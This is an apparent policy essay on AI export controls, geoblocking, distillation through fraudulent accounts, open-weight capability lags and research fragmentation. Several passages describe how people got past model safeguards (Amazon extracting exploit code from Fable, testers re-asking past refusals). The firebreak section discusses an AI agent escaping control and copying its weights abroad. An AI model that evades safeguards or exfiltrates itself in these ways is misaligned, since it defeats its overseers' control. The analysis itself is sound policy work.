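The American order of June 2026 tried to restrict access by nationality, which is harder to check than location or ownership. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

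Amazon researchers prompted the order by finding a way past Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the order withheld nothing that a foreign attacker could not get elsewhere, at least as far as the reported technique goes. That conclusion does not extend to the full abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

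Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the requirement was lawful. Giving a foreigner controlled technology in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there has been a "release" of the technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or the source code. The essay notes that in 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. The essay argues that this reply would be weak, because people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished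 programs. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before it ended.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners because, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, it does not collect nationality data, for privacy reasons. Ordinary geoblocking would not have helped, because it filters users by location. It could have admitted a German student in Boston, whom the order excluded, and blocked an American tourist in Berlin, whom the order did not exclude.

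Asking every user for a passport would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists cases where the provider can't tell who is using the model. A company may have built the model into its sales software or coding tools, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them, and an autonomous agent may send requests without a human user. Anthropic sees only the corporate customer. Only that customer knows which of its staff are foreign, and its own tools may not track this.

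The order ended because Anthropic changed the model's safeguards and made promises to the US government. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three conditions to which Anthropic had agreed. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The conditions did not include nationality checks, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

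Mythos, by contrast, returned on 26 June to chosen partners, which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. A provider can manage a list of a hundred known organizations, each with a contract and a contact person, much more easily than it can sort the general public. OpenAI was using the same method at the time, having limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

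R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. This describes the difficulty of controlling files that people have already copied, but it fits a hosted model less well, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic cut off access there within hours. This would have worked if the government had wanted to deny Mythos to the whole world, but it wanted to deny it to foreigners, and the servers could not distinguish them from other users. Some of those foreigners were testing the model's safety or working for Anthropic.

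### WannaCry and the firebreak argument

A country that can disconnect its network from the rest of the internet might be able to use that ability as a firebreak against a cyberattack run by AI, or against an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control and is moving from machine to machine. If so, fragmentation would offer a safety benefit that geoblocks cannot, because it would limit the damage from a capability already in use, whereas geoblocks only keep people from getting access to it.

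The WannaCry worm of May 2017 is a useful test because it spread across the world within hours and hit hard in the country with the most elaborate border filter. WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It searched for computers that answered on port 445, which Windows uses for sharing files, and broke in through a software flaw using a leaked American intelligence tool, so it could spread without anyone opening an attachment. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many people had not installed it.

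Machines infected in the outbreak contacted a server controlled by the security company Kryptos Logic. Its *WannaCry* (2017) reports about 727,000 internet addresses of likely victims in roughly two weeks, with measurable effects in 90 countries. Many computers can share one address, and China dominated the addresses with the most contacts. Chen's *Why China's universities are so vulnerable to WannaCry global cyberattack* reports that the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 counted almost 30,000 infected organizations in China, including more than 4,300 educational institutions. AFP's *China denies universities hit hard by ransomware* (2017) reports that the authorities disputed the extent of the damage. Qihoo 360 sells protection against such attacks and the government had its own reasons to play them down, so the true number is uncertain. The worm did get into China, though, and it took down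 the payment systems at PetroChina's petrol stations for about 12 hours.

The Great Firewall targeted banned sites and the tools for reaching them, not connections to the file-sharing ports of office computers, which the worm used to spread. Little of the worm's traffic had to cross the border, either. Once it had infected some machines inside China, it could spread from them through domestic networks, where the national firewall does not operate.

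Filtering inside China's networks may have helped against WannaCry. Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017) reports that most Chinese internet providers had already blocked port 445, but that many public institutions had not, including universities, police offices and petrol stations. Much of the news of damage came from these places. Unlicensed and outdated copies of Windows, which do not receive security updates, were also common in China, so the pattern does not prove that the port block limited the damage. But it suggests that blocking one vulnerable service inside each network protects more than a filter at the national border does.

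The way WannaCry was stopped is a problem for the firebreak argument, because it depended on infected computers being able to reach an outside web address. Each time the worm started on a computer, it tried to contact an unregistered address made of random-looking letters. It encrypted the files if the attempt failed and quit if it succeeded. A researcher at Kryptos Logic registered the address on the first day to track the infections, and found out afterwards that this had halted the damage. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the researcher's own account, suggests that the check was a clumsy attempt to detect whether analysts were studying the program.

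So a computer was safer if it could reach a particular server abroad. Kryptos Logic warned that some firewall operators and internet providers might have blocked the address because they thought it was malicious, putting their users at greater risk. A reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site where security specialists report attacks, said an internet provider had disconnected them just for looking up the address. If China had cut its foreign connections on the second day, newly infected machines there would have gone on encrypting files while those elsewhere stopped. The contacts that Kryptos Logic logged from China show that the Great Firewall let this traffic through, and the company estimated that the open connection spared millions of systems worldwide.

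Few attackers will be careless enough to leave a kill switch like WannaCry's, but the remedies for most attacks come over the same connections as the attacks themselves. Security updates, new antivirus signatures and warnings from foreign specialists all have to cross the border, so a country that closes it after an attack has arrived blocks the remedies without removing the attack. Closing it beforehand would work better, but the country would have to know when to do so, and WannaCry had reached much of the world before most people had heard of it.

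Isolation also does little to protect others from the isolated country. Kryptos Logic described code in an early version of WannaCry that matched a program from the Lazarus group, which researchers sometimes link to North Korea, but it did not consider the match conclusive about who was responsible. The US government blamed North Korea that December. If the US was right, one of the worst worms of the decade came from a country whose people are almost entirely cut off from the global internet.

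### What a border filter cannot see

An attack run by AI would be harder for a border filter to recognize than WannaCry was. WannaCry did the same thing everywhere, and an operator could stop much of it by closing one port. An AI agent can try another route when the first one fails. Much of what it does also looks like normal activity, such as logging in with a stolen password, reading documentation, or sending encrypted requests to a cloud service that many of the country's businesses use. The filter can see the name of the cloud service but not what the requests contain. Blocking the whole service would stop the agent but also cut off those businesses.

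Border filters would miss many attacks. An attacker can rent a server or run an open-weight model inside the target country, which makes all the relevant traffic domestic. More of this traffic would pass through Russia's filters, which sit inside providers' networks, than through China's, but the same encryption would hide its contents. The AI agents that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 used ordinary internet connections, and the place to stop them was the test environment they came from.

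The firebreak argument is strongest when an agent tries to copy itself abroad, because it would have to move its model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A network operator can notice a transfer that large to an unfamiliar destination, and a cap on foreign traffic, like the one Russia has considered, would slow it down. But the cap would have to apply to the network the agent was leaving, and data centres are the customers most likely to get an exemption. An agent that stays on its original servers and controls a computer abroad avoids these obstacles, because the commands it sends use very little data.

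Cutting all foreign connections would stop even those commands. Iran has done roughly this to its population, causing them great harm, and China came close for 74 minutes in August 2025. China's cutoff is weak evidence that disconnecting works as a safeguard, because it blocked foreign websites that might have carried a security warning but left remote login working, which is how an intruder would normally control a computer from abroad.

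## Do dangerous AI capabilities reach other countries anyway?

Dangerous AI capabilities mostly do reach other countries, and within months. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored as high on a broad index as the best public American model had 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Geoblocks make distillation harder, though Chinese developers have found ways around them. They don't stop capabilities from spreading through published papers, researchers who change jobs, or weights that anyone can download. A delay of a few months still gives people time to fix their software, but it helps less if the model that eventually arrives has no safeguards.

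### Papers, people and stolen files

Much of what a developer needs to know is public. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. National internet barriers do little to block such research, because the main preprint servers are open to readers in China. Companies themselves limit what is shared by not publishing their methods. When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024, it did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025 and published its own method. Raschka puts the gap between the two releases at 130 days, so secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months at most.

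Researchers also carry unpublished knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, moved to the Chinese company ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research there. Network filters cannot slow such moves, but visas, employment contracts and travel bans can. The American order of June 2026, however, applied to people as well as traffic, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

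Some employees steal files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Ding had uploaded them to a personal cloud account from inside the United States, so blocking foreign users would not have stopped him.

Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief gets the whole model without having to train anything. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's newest model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), or about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. The developer's own security is much more likely than a border filter to stop such a copy.

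American complaints about Chinese developers have mostly concerned distillation, not the theft of model weights. Such theft may be rare, or companies may not notice it or may not want to admit it. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has proposed that Washington and Beijing agree on red lines that would include model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think such an agreement is too ambitious for the two governments' next round of talks.

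### Distillation through a geoblock

Distillation requires steady use of another company's hosted model, so geoblocking should hinder it more than any other route. Yet American companies have complained about distillation since January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence of this. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediary services that hide where requests come from.

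Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account the same month. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately, so a large operation is much easier to hide across thousands of accounts than in one.

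The developers targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which turns each answer into a training example. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to that model.

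The developers reached these models through commercial proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic caught the campaigns by looking for shared payment methods, synchronized timing and tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, and by matching some request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These methods don't depend on where a request seems to come from, so they would work without a geoblock. The geoblock contributed by forcing the developers to pay intermediaries and use false accounts. Since then Anthropic has built automatic detectors, tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that the networks favoured, and passed technical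 details to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training.

None of the three developers had replied in public when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusations in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, and it means some distillation happens without access to the service, since people everywhere post chatbot answers online. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate when developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

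How much the Chinese developers gained from distillation is unclear. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips and competes with these developers, argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that outsiders are therefore wrong to take it as proof that the controls have failed. But Anthropic's figures count requests and don't measure how much those requests improved any model. Distillation alone would rarely make a model better than the one it learned from. Yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), so Moonshot must be doing much of the work itself.

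### Mirrors, and weights that flow out of China

China itself blocks Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, but Chinese users have two easy substitutes. HF-Mirror, a volunteer project, copies files from Hugging Face, and programmers can make their usual download tools use it by changing one setting. If a model's developer requires permission for access, HF-Mirror users still have to apply on Hugging Face itself. ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2022, is a full alternative where developers publish models directly.

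A block on model files fails if even one copy gets through, because a mirror site can then distribute it. That copy is identical to the original, whereas a distilled model is an imperfect imitation. The block on Hugging Face is therefore somewhat inconvenient for Chinese researchers but probably deprives them of very little capability.

Most key open-weight models now come from China. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight releases since 2023, with links to Hugging Face. Two of the eight from 2023 and 2024 are Chinese, as are nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models.

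Western restrictions on DeepSeek's app do not cover these files. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Access to strong models in countries without a leading developer therefore depends more on what Chinese companies publish than on American geoblocks.

### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a capability lag is to score many models on the same tests, take the follower's score, and find when a leader first reached it. Raschka did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Epoch AI, a research organization, merges many benchmarks into one index. CAISI combines benchmarks from five domains using a method adapted from exam design, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. *The State of Open Source AI* uses a curve that Mozilla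 fitted to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

Two of the measurements cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network. Epoch AI's researchers used a cybersecurity version of their index, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize in *The Epoch Brief*.

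| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Chinese) with public closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model with public closed models, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Open with closed models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
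| Mozilla | Open with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | Open with closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open with closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

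Some of the variation in the lag comes from the choice of date. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model had not changed, but the lag grows by a day each day until the next open release.

The choice of tests matters more. Developers can train on public benchmarks or very similar tasks, so the larger gap on private tests is probably closer to the truth. The gap also depends on the ability being tested. Kimi K3 led in front-end coding but was well behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code,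 while the best models did so about 20 times.

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found that on short hacking tasks it performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier.

Margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. But the margin on K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, from below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 to above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. That score alone is consistent with any lag from zero to more than eight months. Averages over many models are steadier, but they do not always agree. The average lag is four months and the average gap is 8 points, but the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late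 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Uneven jumps at the frontier may explain the mismatch.

All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than the lag behind the best one on sale, by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

The American open-weight models are evidence against attributing the Chinese lag to barriers. Amazon's Ergo, the best of them, trailed by 177 days, almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon faces neither a geoblock nor chip controls. Amazon may be trying less hard, and American companies have more to fear from a lawsuit if they distil a competitor's model. Still, a lag of several months can evidently arise without these barriers. None of these measurements can show how much longer or shorter the Chinese lag would be under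 different rules.

### What a six-month delay is worth

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower is on the same curve but some months late, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of 2 raised to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time). For a six-month lag:

2^(6 / 3.6) = 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2

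Suppose the leader can complete tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, and the follower is six months behind. The follower can then complete tasks of about seven and a half hours. Six months later the follower reaches 24 hours, but the leader has reached about 76. At both points, the leader can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower can. With a three-month lag, they would be only 1.8 times as long.

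The calculation assumes that open and closed models follow the same growth curve, but there is little evidence for that. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. At those rates, a 4.4-month lag is a factor of 1.74, and open models would close it in about eleven months. But if closed models are doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's newer figure suggests, the gap is slowly widening. Since a modest revision to one growth rate can reverse the trend, it would be unwise to plan on the lag staying at six months.

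Defenders may also care little about the factor of 3.2, which measures the leader's advantage over the follower on a given day. A hospital or a bank wants to know how long it has before attackers can do a particular thing that the leader's model can do now, which is six months whether progress is fast or slow. Faster progress does help defenders who are allowed to use the leader's model, because it puts their tools further ahead of the attackers'. Defenders shut out by a barrier still have six months, but without the better tools.

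### How well defenders use the time

The argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to repair what the new capability would break. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for this preparation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could fix their systems first. By July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese users still benefit when a participant fixes software used worldwide.

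Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, a little below the 165 of the Mythos preview from April. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. So defenders had at least six months before anything similar was free to download.

They lost some of that time. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Disputes in Washington were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The June order then shut foreign defenders out of the newer Mythos 5, and in mid-July the government was still limiting that model to approved American users. That delay of about a month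 used up a sixth of a six-month lead, which weakens the case for the barrier.

Publishing a security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Finding flaws faster therefore helps only if the fixes also reach users faster.

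Some people called the rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the risks started to become real, but also thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working. Both readings are reasonable, because defenders can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, but attackers can exploit it until it is fixed.

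The case for delay is weaker in biology. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies take much longer, so a lead of a few months gives less protection. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards apply only to the companies' hosted models, not to models elsewhere that gain the same capability.

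### Safeguards when the follower arrives

The models that arrive later often have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from working on attacks either. These results can't be compared directly with those for the American models, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But an American company can leave its safeguards on for the public and fix them when somebody gets past them, as Anthropic did with Fable, whereas users can train the refusals out of an open-weight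 model.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, and that distillation therefore spreads capabilities without them. This is probably true by default, because a student model learns what its developer asks the teacher about. But Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write answers that avoid politically sensitive topics, so a developer can distil caution when it wants to. Whether a distilled model has safeguards depends largely on its developer's choice.

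Moonshot, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused, limited the hacking ability of its newest model, K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning practice environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

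The reduction is small compared with the improvement from one model to the next. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the predecessor scored 33%. Without the filter, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. Most of the hacking skill seems to have come with the improvement in coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filter may also have come late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more of the training that follows the first, largest stage, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

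Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is a stronger safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker has to train the model in the missing skill. That takes suitable data and, for a model of this size, a lot of computing power. A state could do this, but a criminal group might not be able to.

Moonshot's motives are hard to separate. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that look for software flaws, so the company may have been anticipating a rule. Moonshot itself said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a promise not to go beyond the frontier, which American companies have so far set with their hosted models. Each time they release a geoblocked model that is better at hacking,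 Moonshot can publish a better model of its own without a geoblock and still keep the promise.

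## Does a divided internet slow the sharing of safety research?

Website blocks probably slow the sharing of AI safety research very little, because most of it is in English and free to read on sites that people in China can normally open. The best evidence that blocks do harm is that after China lost Google, the output of economists there fell by about 28% compared with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. AI researchers today have more ways around a block than those economists had. Joint work between American and Chinese researchers is under more strain, mostly from sanctions, visas and suspicion. The longest delays affect knowledge that governments and companies deliberately withhold because attackers could also use it.

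### When China lost Google

In January 2010 Google decided to stop censoring its search results in China, and by the end of June people there could no longer use some of its main services. In a survey by the journal *Nature* shortly before the withdrawal, more than 80% of almost 800 Chinese researchers said they used Google search to find papers.

Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, used the withdrawal to measure how losing a search engine affects research. They compared how the output of 1,141 economists at mainland universities and 1,004 at universities in Hong Kong and Taiwan changed from 2007 to 2017. They chose economics because it needs little equipment, so a loss of information should show up directly in publications.

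The two groups' output moved in parallel before 2010. Afterwards, the mainland economists' publications fell by about 28% relative to the other group's, and citations of their work fell by about 30%. These figures divide credit for each paper among its co-authors. The average mainland economist lost about 0.08 of a paper a year. The quarter whose earlier work had the most impact lost more (39.5% of publications and 37.5% of citations), while economists with foreign co-authors lost less (20% and 22%). This supports access to information as the explanation, since a colleague abroad can send a paper or mention a new result. Economists at China's elite universities, who might have had approved access through VPNs, did no better than the rest.

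The timing fits this explanation less well. The drop appeared in 2011, although *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* cites estimates that peer review in economics takes six to eighteen months on average. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that losing Google held up papers already in their last rounds of revision, in which case part of the drop was a delay and not a permanent loss. The effect then faded, even though China blocked Google completely in June 2014, during the study period. If lost access had caused the whole drop, the complete block should have caused another, unless economists had found substitutes by then. The sample is also narrow, because it excludes more than 39,000 authors who had not published both before and after 2010, and everyone who had moved between countries.

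In *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) studied China's complete block of Google in 2014. They matched US patents by inventors in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew less on knowledge far from their own field, and the economic value of their inventions fell. Because the papers and patents they might have read were still online, Zheng and Wang argue that Google had not only saved people time but also helped them find and absorb unfamiliar ideas. The block had a weaker effect on inventors with many collaborators and a stronger effect in fields close to science.

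Companies that relied on foreign knowledge also saw a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of their innovation, Kong, Lin and colleagues found in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*. These companies cited fewer foreign patents too. The fall was greater in regions with local web filters, but Hussinger and Palladini found no such difference among economists.

All three studies found a loss, and in each it was smaller for those who had other routes to foreign knowledge. The size of the loss is less certain, because comparing the mainland with its neighbours can mistake anything else that changed only on the mainland at about the same time, such as how universities reward publication, for the effect of losing Google.

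### Deleting citations at the American border

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) simulates a much more severe barrier. It starts from papers that acknowledge US National Science Foundation funding and follows citations forward from paper to paper until they reach a patent. About 360,000 papers connect to a patent, typically in three steps. Most of the paths begin and end in the United States, but foreign researchers wrote 56% of the papers in between. The simulation deletes a growing share of the citations that cross the American border, chosen at random, and recomputes each path as the shortest route that remains.

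| Border-crossing citations deleted | Paths ending in American patents | Paths ending in foreign patents | American innovation productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −11% | −7% | −9% |
| 100% | −16% | −64% | −50% |

Productivity here means the number of paths that end in American patents, divided by the number of American papers on those paths. Much of the 50% fall follows from this definition. American researchers now write about 55% of the papers in the middle of these paths. If paths could not include foreign papers, Americans would have to write all of the papers in the middle, which would cut productivity by about 45% even if nothing else changed. In AI, the fall under a complete cutoff was more than 50%.

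The simulation treats a deleted citation as knowledge that never arrived, but people also learn about results from talks and colleagues, or work them out for themselves. The simulation is more useful for showing how losses grow as citations disappear. Knowledge still spread by other routes when half the citations were deleted, and losses became severe only when every route was closed. AI research is a long way from that point, since researchers on both sides can use the main preprint servers.

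### Why AI researchers may lose less

The Google studies mainly measured how hard it was to find foreign work. This should be less of a problem for AI researchers, who mostly write in English, including in China, and post their papers on preprint servers before a journal or conference accepts them. A researcher in Beijing can also ask a Chinese chatbot to find and summarize papers, which economists could not do in 2010. And the traces of ChatGPT in Chinese preprints show that scientists there will get around a block to use a tool they want.

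Chinese AI researchers have kept up with the research frontier, although Hussinger and Palladini warned that Chinese researchers might lose touch with it and stay behind. In 2025 Chinese institutions overtook American ones in papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) shows that Chinese AI patents also cite American AI patents far more intensively than other Chinese patents do. Still, Chinese researchers might have done even better without the blocks.

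The harm may also be greater in AI than in economics. Zheng and Wang found larger effects in fields close to science, and Hussinger and Palladini think fields that need special equipment could lose more. For AI safety, the equipment is software and models. Anyone can read a paper about how Claude behaves under pressure, but a researcher in China who wants to repeat the experiment has to get past Anthropic's geoblock. Open-weight models solve part of this problem. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), *WIRED* analyzed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found Meta's Llama models in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions and Alibaba's Qwen models in more than 60 by American authors. But findings about an open model may not hold for the strongest hosted models, whose dangers matter most.

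Research flows less easily from China to the United States than in the other direction. Across science as a whole, Chinese researchers have a far stronger tendency to cite American work than the reverse, and Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). No filter stops Americans from opening Chinese preprints, so habit, language and reputation probably explain most of the imbalance.

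Chinese data controls restrict some material. In March 2023 CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic work, told foreign university libraries that they would lose access to some of its collections from April, including dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Chinese regulators had opened a security review of CNKI the year before. The loss to technical safety research is probably small, because the leading Chinese groups publish in English. The loss is greater for anyone studying how Chinese officials and companies think about AI risk, because those officials and companies mostly write about it in Chinese.

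Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, makes up for some of this by reporting on Chinese research in English. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers research on safer protein-design models and on the risk that AI agents copy themselves, as well as new Chinese guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Readers who don't know Chinese depend heavily on a few organizations like this one.

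### Joint work between American and Chinese researchers

Pairs of American and Chinese authors make up about 12.4% of international collaboration in AI, the largest share for any two countries, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). But a large share is expected, because the two countries also produce the most research. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to calculate how many joint papers each pair of countries would write if they chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together and cited each other more over that period, but both numbers fell further below what chance would predict.

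Other sources suggest the trend has continued. According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang, who studies innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. *WIRED* found that about 3% of NeurIPS papers involved both American and Chinese institutions.

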